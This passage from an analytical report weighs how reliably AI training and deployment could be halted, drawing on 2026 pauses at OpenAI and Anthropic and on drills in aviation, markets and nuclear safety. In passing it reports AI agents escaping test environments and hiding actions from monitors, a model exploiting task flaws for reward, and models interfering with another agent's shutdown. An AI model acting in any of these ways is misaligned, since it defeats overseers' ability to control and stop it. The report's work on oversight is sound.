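This time OpenAI tested its defences before restarting. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws and found no easy route to the internet that would also have hidden the agents' activity from its monitors. According to The Tribune, OpenAI also improved its shutdown systems. That could be the most relevant detail for anyone designing a drill, but The Tribune does not explain what was wrong with those systems.

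OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed frontier training 22 days earlier, without internet access. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had published findings from a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that they had found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

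### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic began looking for similar incidents only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It found three cases in which its models had reached real systems through a misconfigured test environment, and reported them on 30 July. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a separate test.

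The alarm came roughly 90 days late, so even a perfect shutdown would have had no effect on the harm. That delay matters more for an emergency shutdown than anything Anthropic did afterwards. Anthropic later conceded that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

In response, the company suspended external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its internal ones. It also paused reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks). This second pause lasted "several weeks", according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which gives no dates. By 31 August, evaluations and most of the training had resumed, but training in some environments was still on hold pending a manual review or a better monitoring tool. Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as the second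 major AI company to reveal such a pause.

The evaluations restarted under new rules. Anthropic asked outside testers to check before each evaluation that the test environment was sealed, to state clearly what the model was allowed to attack, and to monitor it continuously. For its own environments, it built a classifier that can block an attempted escape, end the task and alert a person.

Companies use evaluations to find out what their models can do, so while evaluations were suspended, Anthropic was learning less about the models that had worried it. Planners of a longer halt would need a safe way to continue some of this testing. OpenAI handled the problem by moving safety and alignment work to its more secure environments first.

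#### Smaller halts earlier in the year

Before these incidents, in February, Anthropic had also discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after the model began exploiting flaws in its tasks to earn rewards. Engineers went back to an earlier saved copy and changed the tasks before continuing. This is evidence that a developer can undo recent training as well as stop it, if the developer notices the problem and has kept the right copy.

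In April the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults and let each one return only after staff had fixed and re-certified it. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict criteria before going back. These projects had clearer conditions for restarting than the government's June order. The comparison is a little unfair, since a company planning its own maintenance has more time to write such conditions.

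OpenAI has described a similar episode, in which it paused internal use of a new model built for long tasks and rebuilt the safeguards around it. Developers evidently interrupt their own work fairly often, and outsiders learn about these interruptions when the developers choose to disclose them.

### The halts side by side

| Question | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | OpenAI, July–August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, summer |
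|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | US government; Anthropic chose to cut off everyone | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| On what authority? | Export controls | Its own | Its own | Its own |
| What stopped? | All customers' access to two models | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; some other research | Training, evaluation and internal inference with tools for the most capable models | External cyber evaluations; higher-risk training environments |
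| How fast? | Unknown; Anthropic announced it the same day | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| What continued? | Other Claude models and competitors' models | Work on other models | Unknown | Lower-risk training |
| How long did it hold? | 18 days until the government lifted the controls | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | 11 days | "Several weeks", longer for some environments |
| Who allowed the restart? | Commerce Department | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
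| Could outsiders see the stop? | Yes, by trying to use the models | No | No | Only the outside testers, for their own evaluations |

The "How fast?" row is the most disappointing, because a planned drill would have recorded those times. The companies may have them in their logs.

The last row reflects a difference between inference and training. Any customer could confirm within a minute that Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5, but customers could not have noticed the pauses in training, since the finished models kept working. Outsiders know about those pauses only because the companies announced them, sometimes after work had resumed. If a government ordered a halt to training, it could not rely on user complaints to learn whether a company had obeyed.

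### What the halts suggest about a wider one

These cases are good evidence that a developer's managers can stop a chosen activity for days or weeks, which was not certain beforehand. OpenAI's staff carried out two pauses in three months while the company was competing hard with Anthropic, and OpenAI says the security work brought "great cost and delays" to its research. The world's largest AI developers can evidently interrupt their training schedules.

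The halts of 2026 are weaker evidence about how reliably attempts to halt AI systems succeed, because companies decide which of their pauses to publish. All four published attempts succeeded, which would be encouraging in a random sample. But a developer that tried to stop a training job and failed for two days would have good reasons not to report it.

#### A halt by many companies at once

OpenAI and Anthropic probably both had parts of their training on hold at the same time in August, though they had no agreement to do so. The US government also intervened at both companies in June. While Fable 5 was offline, the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). An optimist could argue that halting the leading American developers together would take only a few more such requests.

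But OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped because their own models had misbehaved, and their managers could see that continuing might bring another embarrassing break-in, lawsuits and perhaps regulation. In a joint halt, a company whose models had caused no trouble would have to stop because another company's models were dangerous, and no company did that in 2026. Both companies could also expect to resume soon, so neither had to decide what to do if the other resumed first. In August, Anthropic distinguished one company's decisions to put safety before speed from pacing across the whole field, which it said needed government coordination and verification.

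Chips also moved from Astra to other models, which is a further reason for caution. People within OpenAI who wanted the restriction to succeed still moved most of the computing power to other work within a week. The incentive to do this would be stronger between companies, because if one developer stopped renting chips, its cloud provider would want to rent them to somebody else.

#### A halt against a company's wishes

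The June order provides the only direct evidence of how an unwilling company responds. Anthropic called the order a mistake and objected to the evidence, but complied. This was the first time the administration had ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* suggested that a government willing to do so could also prohibit other hazardous activities, such as fully automating AI development.

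That would be a considerable step, because the June order concerned access to finished models, which customers reached through services that Anthropic could close. An order against automating research would concern work inside the company, and officials would have to know which jobs to stop and whether those jobs had stopped. The June order also relied on Anthropic's cooperation. Nobody had to seize a server or cut a cable, so it did not test whether the government could enforce the order if the company refused.

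Anthropic also had fairly good reasons to cooperate. It kept most of its business, it could expect the dispute to end soon, and it had long argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. Fighting the order might have delayed Fable 5's return. A company facing a five-year ban on its main activity would have more to gain from resisting, so we can infer little from Anthropic's compliance about how that company would behave.

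Still, the sceptics can go too far, because what happened in June is a reason to expect that a developer would comply if another government with the same legal powers wanted an emergency shutdown of one model. It also showed that the US government would take a leading American model away from its customers, which had been reasonable to doubt, particularly when the president was opposed to slowing AI down. The government acted on a Friday evening, on the basis of a report about a product that was three days old.

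#### A halt in several countries

The June order affected people all over the world because it applied to an American company with customers in other countries. No foreign government had to agree to it. The US government could probably do the same to any model that runs only on computers an American developer controls.

The order had no effect on foreign developers. Anthropic found that other models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and a US directive to Anthropic could not make Kimi K2.7 unavailable. None of the halts of 2026 involved a Chinese developer or two governments acting together, so they provide almost no evidence about whether China would stop its companies if the United States stopped its own. They might have made agreement slightly harder, since foreign customers who lost access overnight now have more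 reason to want a model from somewhere else.

Companies could make the next unplanned halt much more informative with little effort. OpenAI has already shown that a developer can publish how its computing power moved between models without revealing what the models were doing. If two companies published such figures for the same weeks, along with the time of each halt order and the time the last job stopped, outsiders could begin to see whether work that stopped at one company had moved to the other.

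## Working out what a partial live drill proves

A live drill could stop a single cluster of chips, one developer, several developers in turn, or all developers at once for an hour. Each tests only part of a full shutdown, so anyone reading the results has to judge how much the untested part matters.

| Live drill | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster, for a few hours | Whether staff and software at one site can stop real jobs and restart them | Jobs that move to the company's other clusters |
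| One developer, at every site | Whether the company knows about everything it is running | Customers and chips that move to rivals |
| Developers in turn, a day each | How much work moves to the companies still running | Faults that appear only when everyone stops together |
| All participating developers, for an hour | Whether shared cloud providers, communications and the electricity grid can cope | Developers who did not take part; pressure to restart after the first hour |

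### What each larger drill adds

The best public evidence on the effect of scale comes from Meta, which rehearses the loss of whole data-centre regions. A region is a group of buildings that share power and network connections. According to @Scale's *The Evolution of Disaster Recovery at Meta* (2023), a full-sized region has five or six buildings and uses up to 150 MW. In the winter of 2022, Meta feared that a European grid operator would tell it to cut one region's power use by 50% to 100%. Its engineers had often cut a region off from users but had never shut down all the servers in a working one, so they began to practise doing that. In the first version of the test, the program managing the shutdown responded to its own stop signal and switched off before it had stopped everything else.

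Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes the effects of this kind of fault. Some programs never received the signal, and nothing that could stop them was still running. Anyone running an AI shutdown drill would be looking for this failure.

Meta had tested its tools for sudden power loss on single sections of a data centre, but it still found weaknesses when it considered an entire region, which is usually 50 to 60 times larger. Its engineers therefore worked up in stages, starting with regions not yet in use and replicas of working regions. They then cut the power to the newest and smallest working regions, and finally to large ones that ran AI, storage and data analysis. The organisers of an AI drill could sensibly follow the same order. They should also expect a drill on a large cluster to fail even after several have succeeded on small ones.

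However, Meta's aim was nearly the opposite of a halt. It keeps spare capacity so that other regions can take over when one fails, and it counts a drill as a success if users notice nothing. In a test of a halt, work that continues in another region has only been displaced. A company that has practised moving its work for ten years may be unusually good at keeping it going when ordered to stop one site, so a drill at a single cluster needs observers who can also see the company's other clusters.

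Stopping one developer everywhere removes that escape route. It also tests whether the company has a complete list of what it runs. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites a definition of "full shutdown" that covers a model's training, the model itself and every derivative under the developer's control. Organisers could use this definition as a checklist and ask an outside team to search for anything still running an hour after the company reports that the shutdown is complete. Customers would presumably turn to other companies in the meantime, and a drill at one developer can't show how many do.

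Stopping developers in turn makes it possible to measure how much work moves to their rivals, if the companies still running share their figures. Suppose Company A normally answers 100 million requests an hour. While it is stopped, its rivals answer 60 million more an hour than usual for that time of day. About 60% of Company A's work has then moved to them. The rivals' cloud providers could similarly report whether anyone had rented the chips that Company A left idle. A rotation would also treat competitors fairly, since each would lose a day.

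Only a joint drill can show what happens when one cloud provider receives five halt orders in the same minute. It can also show whether the companies' emergency contacts all depend on the same telephone network. An hour is long enough to find these faults, but too short for customers to sign contracts abroad or for lawyers to get a hearing. The organisers would have to warn the grid operator and probably stop the sites in stages.

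A joint drill could also be illegal. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal for developers to pause together when a model shows dangerous capabilities, names antitrust law as a major obstacle. Competitors who agree to withdraw their products at once may look like a cartel, even if they do it for only an hour and for safety. In one version of the proposal, a single auditor evaluates several developers' models. In a drill, that auditor could tell each company separately when to stop, so the companies would not have to share their plans. A government order or a written exemption would be legally safer.

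### The valve that moves part of the way

Chemical plants have a similar problem with their emergency valves. A valve may stay open for years and then have to close immediately to prevent an explosion. Closing it completely would be the best test, but that stops the plant. Engineers therefore turn it partway and back, which shows that it has not stuck. Process Industry Informer's *Partial Stroke Tests* describes tests that rotate the valve's stem by at least 15 degrees.

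Moving the valve slightly reveals some hidden faults, but it won't show, for example, whether the valve would seal tightly when closed. According to Process Industry Informer, this kind of test typically detects between 40% and 90% of dangerous hidden faults. A partial live drill similarly tests part of a halt often and leaves the rest untested until a full stop, which may happen rarely.

Engineers use this approximation for the chance that the valve fails when somebody needs it:

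average chance of failure on demand = C·λ·Tp/2 + (1−C)·λ·Tf/2

Here C is the coverage of the partial test, and λ is the number of hidden failures that arise per year. Tp is the time between partial tests and Tf the time between full tests, both in years. The factors of one half appear because, at a random moment, the last test was on average half an interval ago. The chance that a fault has developed since then is roughly λ times that period.

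Suppose an off switch develops one hidden fault every ten years, so λ = 0.1, and that any such fault would make a halt fail. Its owners carry out a full stop every five years. Without partial drills, the average chance of failure is 0.1 × 5/2 = 0.25. They then add a partial drill every three months that can reveal 60% of the faults:

- faults that the partial drills can reveal contribute 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.25/2 = 0.0075;
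- faults that only a full stop can reveal contribute 0.4 × 0.1 × 5/2 = 0.10.

The total is about 0.11, less than half the original figure. But nearly all of the remaining 0.11 comes from faults that the partial drills never test, so holding the drills more often would barely lower it.

| Programme | Average chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Full stop every five years, no partial drills | 0.250 |
| Adding a partial drill every three months | 0.108 |
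| Adding one every month instead | 0.103 |
| Adding one every week instead | 0.101 |
| Every three months, but with coverage of 80% | 0.060 |
| Every three months, with a full stop every two and a half years | 0.058 |

An organiser who already holds a drill every three months should spend any extra money on broadening it. Going from quarterly to weekly drills adds about 48 drills a year but lowers the chance of failure by less than one percentage point. Adding a cloud provider or a government official who has never taken part might lower it much more.

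The formula gives results that are slightly too high here, because it is most accurate when the chance of failure is small. An exact calculation gives about 0.21 without partial drills and 0.10 with them, which does not change the advice.

*Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), reaches the same conclusion for an invented valve. A full test every four years leaves a 0.032 chance of failure. Partial tests every three months cut this to 0.015, but even hourly tests could not bring it below 0.014. Most of that minimum comes from "other unknown failures", which in the example have six times the failure rate of the one named fault that the partial test misses. HSE warns readers not to use its figures for real equipment, but the example is realistic in allowing more for unknown faults than for the named one.

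HSE also says, as a rule of thumb, that full tests should be much more frequent than real emergencies, so that a fault shows up in a test first. This is harder to achieve with an off switch. If a society needs a wide halt about once every ten years and tests a full stop every five, it can expect one emergency for every two tests, which is a poor margin by the standards of a chemical plant.

### Where AI differs from a valve

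Nobody has ever carried out a full stop of frontier AI, and none is scheduled. Tf is therefore unknown and possibly infinite, so the faults that partial drills can't detect keep accumulating. With the same λ and C as before, these faults arise at a rate of 0.04 a year. The chance that at least one exists is 18% after five years, 33% after ten and 55% after twenty, however well the partial drills go.

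Those figures also assume that everything worked at the start. That is reasonable for a valve, since engineers can close it fully before the plant opens. But an off switch may contain a part that has never worked, such as a legal power that a court would reject. If there is a 30% chance of such a defect in a part the drill doesn't test, the chance of failure in the earlier example rises from 11% to about 38%.

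C is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If the drills can reveal only 20% of the faults, the chance of failure is about 0.20, barely better than the 0.25 without drills. An independent team could improve the guess by planting harmless faults before a drill, such as a wrong telephone number or an account missing from the inventory. If the drill exposes 12 of 20, its coverage of faults like these is around 60%. The team can only plant faults it has thought of, so this figure is more likely to be too high than too low.

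Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained* reports that Perez examined 1,213 AI incidents and found no usable way of stopping the system in roughly 80% of them. In four out of five of those cases, the missing element was legal rather than technical. If wide halts would fail for similar reasons, a drill in which engineers voluntarily stop their own cluster could have coverage nearer 20% than 60%. This inference is loose because the incidents were not attempts to halt frontier AI, but it is a good reason to doubt high coverage estimates for any drill that doesn't include a legal order.

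Unlike valves, people change their behavior in response to drills. A customer who loses a model for one hour every month will probably arrange to use a rival's model during that hour. A real halt would then harm customers less, so there would be less pressure to lift it, but more of the work would move elsewhere. Cloud providers might learn to rent out the chips that drills leave idle. A developer that wanted to evade a halt could study what the drills check and move its work to whatever they leave out. Coverage would then be lower in a real halt than in any drill, even if the original estimate was right.

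Drills may also change the political will for a halt, though it is unclear in which direction. *AI pause the case for ASAP*, a forum post from 2026, argues that pausing AI once would make it much easier to pause again, since many people withhold support mainly because a pause seems impossible. Some commenters pointed to COVID-19. Governments gained practice in imposing restrictions, but many people came to resent them, and opponents have since had time to organise. Another commenter thought an early pause was about as likely to hurt a later one as to help it. A one-hour drill should provoke much less resentment than a lockdown, unless it goes badly wrong.

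The formula is still useful for choosing between drills because it shows which untested part contributes most to the risk, but it can't give a believable estimate of the chance that a worldwide halt would fail.

### What a clean record shows

An alternative to estimating λ is to count how often drills succeed. The table below uses the same 95% bound as the earlier examples of sampled chips and timed halt orders. If *n* independent drills all succeed, the bound is the failure rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

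| Successes without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as (95% confidence) | Time needed at one drill every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | One day |
| 10 | 26% | About two and a half years |
| 30 | About 10% | Seven and a half years |
| 59 | 5% | Nearly fifteen years |

Ten successes in ten drills would not be very surprising even if one halt in five failed, since the chance of that result would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A company that holds a drill every three months would need more than seven years of unbroken success to show that its failure rate is below about 10%. By then it would have replaced most of its chips and probably many of its staff, so the early successes would be weak evidence about its current equipment. Drilling ten sites each quarter would produce 30 results within nine months. But if the sites share managers and software, one fault may affect all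 of them, and the 30 results could provide much less evidence than 30 independent ones.

The bound applies only to the part of the halt that the drills tested. Thirty successful shutdowns of one cluster are fairly good evidence about shutting down that cluster, but they give no upper bound on how often a minister's order would fail to reach it.

The conditions of a drill matter as much as its scale. Financial Express describes an experiment by Amelie Knecht, Ulysse Schaller and colleagues in which 17 AI models had the chance to interfere with the shutdown of another agent. They did so in 38.3% of runs with several agents and in 8.4% of control runs. These were laboratory tests and don't show that agents would resist a real shutdown. But if a company's shutdowns failed at those rates, and it ran ten drills only under conditions like the controls, it would have a 42% chance of all ten succeeding.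 Its shutdowns would still fail 38% of the time in emergencies involving a team of agents.

Facebook's 2021 outage shows the same limit outside the laboratory. On 4 October it lost its backbone, the network that connects its data centres, and its services disappeared from the internet for about six hours. Facebook (2021) wrote that years of drills had prepared its engineers to restore services safely, but that they had never rehearsed losing the backbone itself. According to BTW Media's *Meta's six-hour disappearance*, the failure also cut off remote access and many internal tools, so engineers had to travel to the data centres and get through their security controls. A halt order that relied on those tools would not have gone through either.

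The record should also include drills that never finish. If organisers call one off because two engineers are ill, they have learned that the halt depends on those engineers, and omitting the attempt hides this. One failure also damages a good record less than managers may fear. If 29 of 30 drills succeed, the failure rate could be up to about 15%, compared with 10% if all 30 succeed. A company that reports the failure and repairs the fault gives outsiders better evidence than one that has a perfect record because it stopped drilling on bad days.

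### What giving notice takes away

When staff know a drill is coming, they can update the contact list, cancel holidays and clear difficult jobs off the cluster. The drill then measures how well the company can halt its AI when prepared, which may be quite different from how well it could do so without warning.

US nuclear inspectors call this preconditioning. In *Preconditioning of Structures, Systems, and Components Before Determining Operability* (1998), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tells them to check equipment in its "as-found" condition. At one plant, workers had lubricated the stems of four safety valves just before a test of how fast the valves moved. The valves may well have passed because of the lubrication, so the test could not show how they would have performed in an accident. The NRC cited the plant for a violation.

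In another case the preparation was accidental. A single switch moved two valves, A and B. Technicians opened both to time valve A, closed them, and opened both again to time valve B. The first opening could have freed valve B if it had been sticking.

Drilling AI developers in turn could cause the same problem. After the first company's drill, its rivals will read about what went wrong, and the cloud providers they share will have had practice. The tenth company may do better than the first only because it went later. Organisers could choose the order at random and keep it secret, and they should treat the first company's result as the best evidence of how unprepared companies would perform.

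The NRC allows some preparation to protect workers or equipment, provided that the plant has evaluated and documented it beforehand and that the protection is worth the lost information. By that standard, an AI company could save a copy of its model before a drill, because protecting weeks of training matters more than the realism lost, but it could not rewrite its shutdown instructions the evening before. To catch such changes, an observer could copy the contact list and the instructions on the day the company receives notice, then compare them with the versions used in the drill.

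The mock attacks that the NRC stages at nuclear plants show why some notice may be unavoidable. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security Report for 2012*, the NRC contacts a plant's owner about six weeks ahead, which removes some of the surprise but is necessary. Power Magazine explains that the plant needs one set of guards for the exercise and another to protect the plant. The NRC has also argued, CBS News reported, that an attack without warning could end with somebody being shot. Plants do use the time to prepare, and a 2003 report by GAO, the investigative arm of the US Congress, documented the security improvements they had made before an earlier series of these exercises.

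An AI drill has fewer dangers of this kind, but a hospital that relies on a model should not lose it without warning. A reasonable compromise is to announce that the drill will happen within a period of, say, two months, but keep the hour secret. The grid operator and a few safety controllers would know the time, while the engineers on duty and the managers who must approve the halt would not. Meta's recent power cuts suggest this is practical for a large company, since its engineers deliberately took no protective steps beforehand.

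Organisers can also measure the effect of notice by running both announced and unannounced drills. If an announced halt typically takes 10 minutes and an unannounced one takes 50, then 40 minutes of the delay depend on preparation. The announced drill shows roughly how fast the equipment can be halted, which matters for a moratorium that starts on a known date. An emergency shutdown is likely to resemble the unannounced drill.

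### Who should watch

Honest mistakes are reason enough to want an outside observer at a drill, even apart from the company's interest in reporting that it went well. Facebook's first large drill is an example. SiliconANGLE (2016) reported that the company began with small exercises that moved users' traffic away from data centres without switching off the servers. In 2014 it ran a drill on a whole region. Jay Parikh, who led the work, said "We turned the entire region off", according to Data Center Knowledge's *Facebook Turned Off Entire Data Center to Test Resiliency* (2014).

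Yet the company's engineers wrote in the @Scale article nine years later that, before their power drills, they had only disconnected regions and had never shut a working one down. "Off" in 2014 most likely meant that the region had stopped serving users, so nobody need have been dishonest. The difference between disconnecting a region and shutting it down hardly mattered for Facebook's purposes, but it would decide the result of a drill to test halting AI training, because chips can keep running in a region that looks shut down from outside.

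An observer therefore needs measurements that do not pass through the company's own reporting system. Gleb Tsipursky, a behavioural scientist who advises companies on adopting AI, makes this point about smaller drills in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*. He asks for an independent check that a stopped agent's queued tasks never run, because a green light on a dashboard is not enough evidence. For a whole cluster, the equivalent would be power readings from individual racks and checks on a random sample of machines that the observer picks after the halt has begun.

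The observer should also choose the time of each drill and keep both the pass marks and the list of attempts, including cancelled ones. Otherwise a company could run 15 drills, publish the ten that worked and claim the 26% bound, even though a third of its attempts had failed. California's proposal for independent testing of shutdown mechanisms would be most useful if it gave the testers these powers.

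The company should not be able to choose or dismiss the observer, because of the pressure on auditors that Saurous described to California's senators.

### What a drill costs

The simplest estimate is the rent on the idle chips. If a company stops 100,000 chips for a day and each would rent for $2 an hour, the cost is:

100,000 × 24 × $2 = $4.8 million

The price of $2 per chip per hour is an assumption, and at $4 the cost would double. At $2, a one-hour drill of the same chips would cost $200,000. If the participating developers had five million chips in total, stopping them all would cost $10 million for an hour or $240 million for a day.

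Chips take time to return to full speed after a drill. If restarting the jobs takes five hours, a one-hour drill loses six hours of computing, which costs $1.2 million for 100,000 chips. An abrupt stop also destroys any training progress since the last saved copy, and losing half an hour of work would add $100,000. An orderly stop avoids that loss but does not test an abrupt halt.

Idle chips may be the smaller part of the loss when a drill interrupts a service. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a paper on how developers should respond when a released model proves dangerous, mentions harm to users and damage to the developer's reputation and finances. It also warns that cautious companies may fall behind less cautious ones, and suggests that companies may need outside incentives to shut a model down. The same applies to drills, which a regulator could make compulsory for every large developer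 so that no company falls behind by taking part.

How many drills a budget can buy depends largely on how quickly the chips restart. If restarts were instant, $4.8 million would pay for 24 one-hour drills of 100,000 chips, and 24 successes would put the failure rate below about 12% with 95% confidence. If restarting meant that each drill took up six hours of chip time, the same money would pay for four drills, and four successes would only put the failure rate below about 53%. A single day-long drill would give almost no evidence about reliability, but it is the only one of these options that lasts long enough to show where the work moves and who starts asking for it to be restored.

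It would make sense for most organisers to hold many short, unannounced drills on small clusters, where stopping 2,000 chips for an hour costs $4,000 plus the cost of the restart, and one long, company-wide drill a year. The small drills would provide enough trials to calculate a bound on reliability. The long drill should test a part of the halt that no earlier drill has covered, such as a cloud provider's night shift or a legally binding order.

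## Rehearsed stops in aviation, markets, public warning and arms control

Nobody has rehearsed a wide halt of AI, but governments have rehearsed other measures on a national scale. In the early 1960s, the United States and Canada cleared their skies of civil aircraft three times. American stock exchanges regularly test a mechanism that stops all share trading, which they used four times in March 2020. In 2011, the US government sent a live test alert to broadcasters across the country, and in 2014, inspectors practised searching for a secret nuclear explosion. The alert and the inspection did not halt any activity, but halting AI would also require orders that reach everyone and inspectors who can detect violations.

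### Grounding civil aircraft

Operation Sky Shield was a series of exercises in which American and British bombers simulated a Soviet nuclear strike. The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly by the United States and Canada, practised finding and intercepting them. The bombers jammed radar and radio, which made the sky unsafe for airliners, so both countries grounded civil aircraft. The figures below come from Smithsonian magazine's *This Is Only a Test*.

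| Exercise | Length of the stop | Commercial flights affected |
|---|---|---|
| Sky Shield I, 10 September 1960 | 6 hours, from 2 a.m. Eastern time | About 1,000 in the US and 310 in Canada (forecast) |
| Sky Shield II, 14 October 1961 | 12 hours, from 1 p.m. | 2,900 |
| Sky Shield III, 2 September 1962 | 5½ hours, from 3 p.m. | 1,800 in the US and 130 in Canada |

The legal order for the longest stop, *Prohibition of Flight During Operation Sky Shield II* (1961), is little more than a page long. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, issued it eight days beforehand. It required pilots to be on the ground or outside the area by the starting time. Flights needed for health or safety, such as firefighting and medical emergencies, were exempt if the operator first told air traffic control the route and purpose. The order also set the minute when the ban would end, and an airliner took off from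 New York seven minutes after that.

This exercise was a good test of whether a whole industry would obey an order for half a day, but not of how quickly controllers could clear the sky, because the airliners had to be down before it began. NORAD and the FAA tested that only in 1962, using 319 light military jets that took off from random, unannounced places. When the alert sounded, controllers had to direct them to civil airports far from the big cities. All 56 jets over Canada were down within 49 minutes, and all 263 over the United States within 72.

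During the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FAA ordered all civil aircraft over the United States to land. According to AINonline's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was ‘Organized Mayhem’* (2001), officials started key procedures from a 1971 emergency plan without formally invoking it. The last publicly acknowledged field test of that plan or its predecessors was in the autumn of 1962. Controllers nevertheless guided several thousand aircraft to landings.

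The 1962 trial had correctly suggested that this was possible, but the rehearsal probably does not explain the success, since hardly anyone on duty in 2001 can have taken part in it. The stop more likely worked because it consisted of tasks that controllers and pilots perform on every shift. Every aircraft also had to land within hours anyway, before its fuel ran out. Ending a computing job is just as routine for an AI company's engineers, but a data centre with a working power supply can run indefinitely. Chip licences that expire would impose a similar time limit.

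The 2001 stop lasted days instead of hours, and it showed how a grounding moves travellers to other transport, which the exercises could not. The railway company Amtrak, which had resumed service by 6 p.m., carried nearly twice its usual load and added 30% more capacity the next day. The 1961 grounding revealed very little about this displacement because it was short and travellers knew about it far enough ahead to choose another time to fly.

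Sky Shield also shows how outsiders can misjudge a drill. In 1961 the public saw that every airliner had been grounded successfully, and 40,000 people visited an open house at Los Angeles airport. They could not see how well the air defences, which the exercise was meant to test, had performed. NORAD's commander praised the exercise highly, while the Defense Department refused to release any analysis. Most of the results became public in 1997. They showed that nearly half the low-flying bombers had escaped detection, and that 40% of those initially detected had then evaded tracking. NORAD had concluded that its defences would have intercepted at most a quarter of the attackers.

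The armed forces learned from the Sky Shield exercises in private. *Operation Sky Shield* (Johnson, 2025) describes how the exercises also exposed weaknesses in American bomber tactics, which commanders then changed. Secrecy was reasonable because the Soviet Union would have read any published results. The organisers of an AI drill would have a similar reason to withhold details that could help somebody evade a halt, but they could still share those details with an independent reviewer.

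NORAD planned a fourth Sky Shield for 1963. The bomber command objected that smaller regional exercises gave better training for less money, and limited quarterly manoeuvres replaced it. That was probably the right choice for training bomber crews. But the manoeuvres did not ground civil aircraft, and the country did not rehearse a nationwide grounding again before 2001.

### Halting the stock market

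A market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all US-listed shares when prices fall very fast. The exchanges introduced it in 1988, after the leading share index fell 22.6% in one day the year before. The current version uses the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 if the fall reaches 13%. Neither pause applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards, shortly before the market closes. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day.

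Nobody has to decide to halt trading during the crisis. A computer system receives a new value of the index every second and compares it with the three thresholds. When the index crosses one, the system alerts the exchanges, which send a halt message for each share.

The official review, *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), describes the rehearsals as well as the real halts. Before 2020 the operators of the shared data feeds ran four tests a year, and each exchange had to join at least two. In 2019 they prepared the first test of reopening on the morning after a 20% fall. The preparation alone exposed two faults. The exchanges had different plans for reopening, and one data feed would have rejected the closing prices that the main exchanges sent it. They corrected both in March 2020.

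That same month, as COVID-19 spread, the index fell far enough to stop trading on four days.

| Date in March 2020 | Time of the halt (market opens at 9:30:00) | Lowest point that day |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.01% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.58% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.18% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.83% |

Each time, the exchanges promptly halted more than 9,000 shares and funds. Every company in the index was trading again within 15 minutes after the halt ended. The restart was quickest on 18 March. The working group thought practice might be one reason, since traders had been unsure of some procedures the first time.

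The faults were in markets linked to share trading. About 5,000 trades in options (contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price) went through after the halts had begun, and the options exchanges had to cancel them. The Chicago exchange that trades futures on the index did not subscribe to the data feeds that carried the halt messages. Its staff learned of the halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute late, by which time about 4,400 contracts had traded. The delay did little damage here, but someone planning an AI halt should check whether any cloud provider would also learn of it only by telephone.

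The working group consisted of the exchanges, the industry's self-regulator and advisers from trading firms, so its members were partly reviewing their own work. It concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the exchanges, agreed that the mechanism had worked but found the evidence of a calming effect inconclusive. An independent study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, found that prices became more volatile just after trading resumed, although it judged the halts helpful overall. Even with records of every trade, it was much easier to establish that trading had stopped than that the stop had helped.

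Four successful halts alone would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 53%, but they are more convincing alongside years of quarterly tests that used the same kind of message. The four halts are weaker evidence about the larger halts. The index came within one percentage point of the 13% threshold on 16 March, but it has never reached that threshold or the 20% one under the current rules, so the evidence about closing the market for a day comes from tests.

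Tests of the messages also could not show whether the thresholds were sensible, because each test started by assuming that the index had crossed one. The circuit breaker's first real use, in October 1997, closed the market early after a fall of about 7%. This was generally considered unnecessary afterwards, and the exchanges raised the lowest threshold to 10%. In May 2010 the market dropped about 9% and rebounded within minutes without triggering a halt, so the exchanges lowered the threshold to 7%. AI drills that start with a halt order have the same limitation, because they can't show whether officials would order a halt too readily or too late.

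The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) made the New York Stock Exchange's version of these rules permanent and attached duties to test them:

- firms must test the mechanism at least once a year, and those in a test must tell the exchange about any messages they could not process;
- the exchange must take part in every industry-wide test and keep records of the results;
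- after any real halt, the exchanges must send the SEC an analysis within six months.

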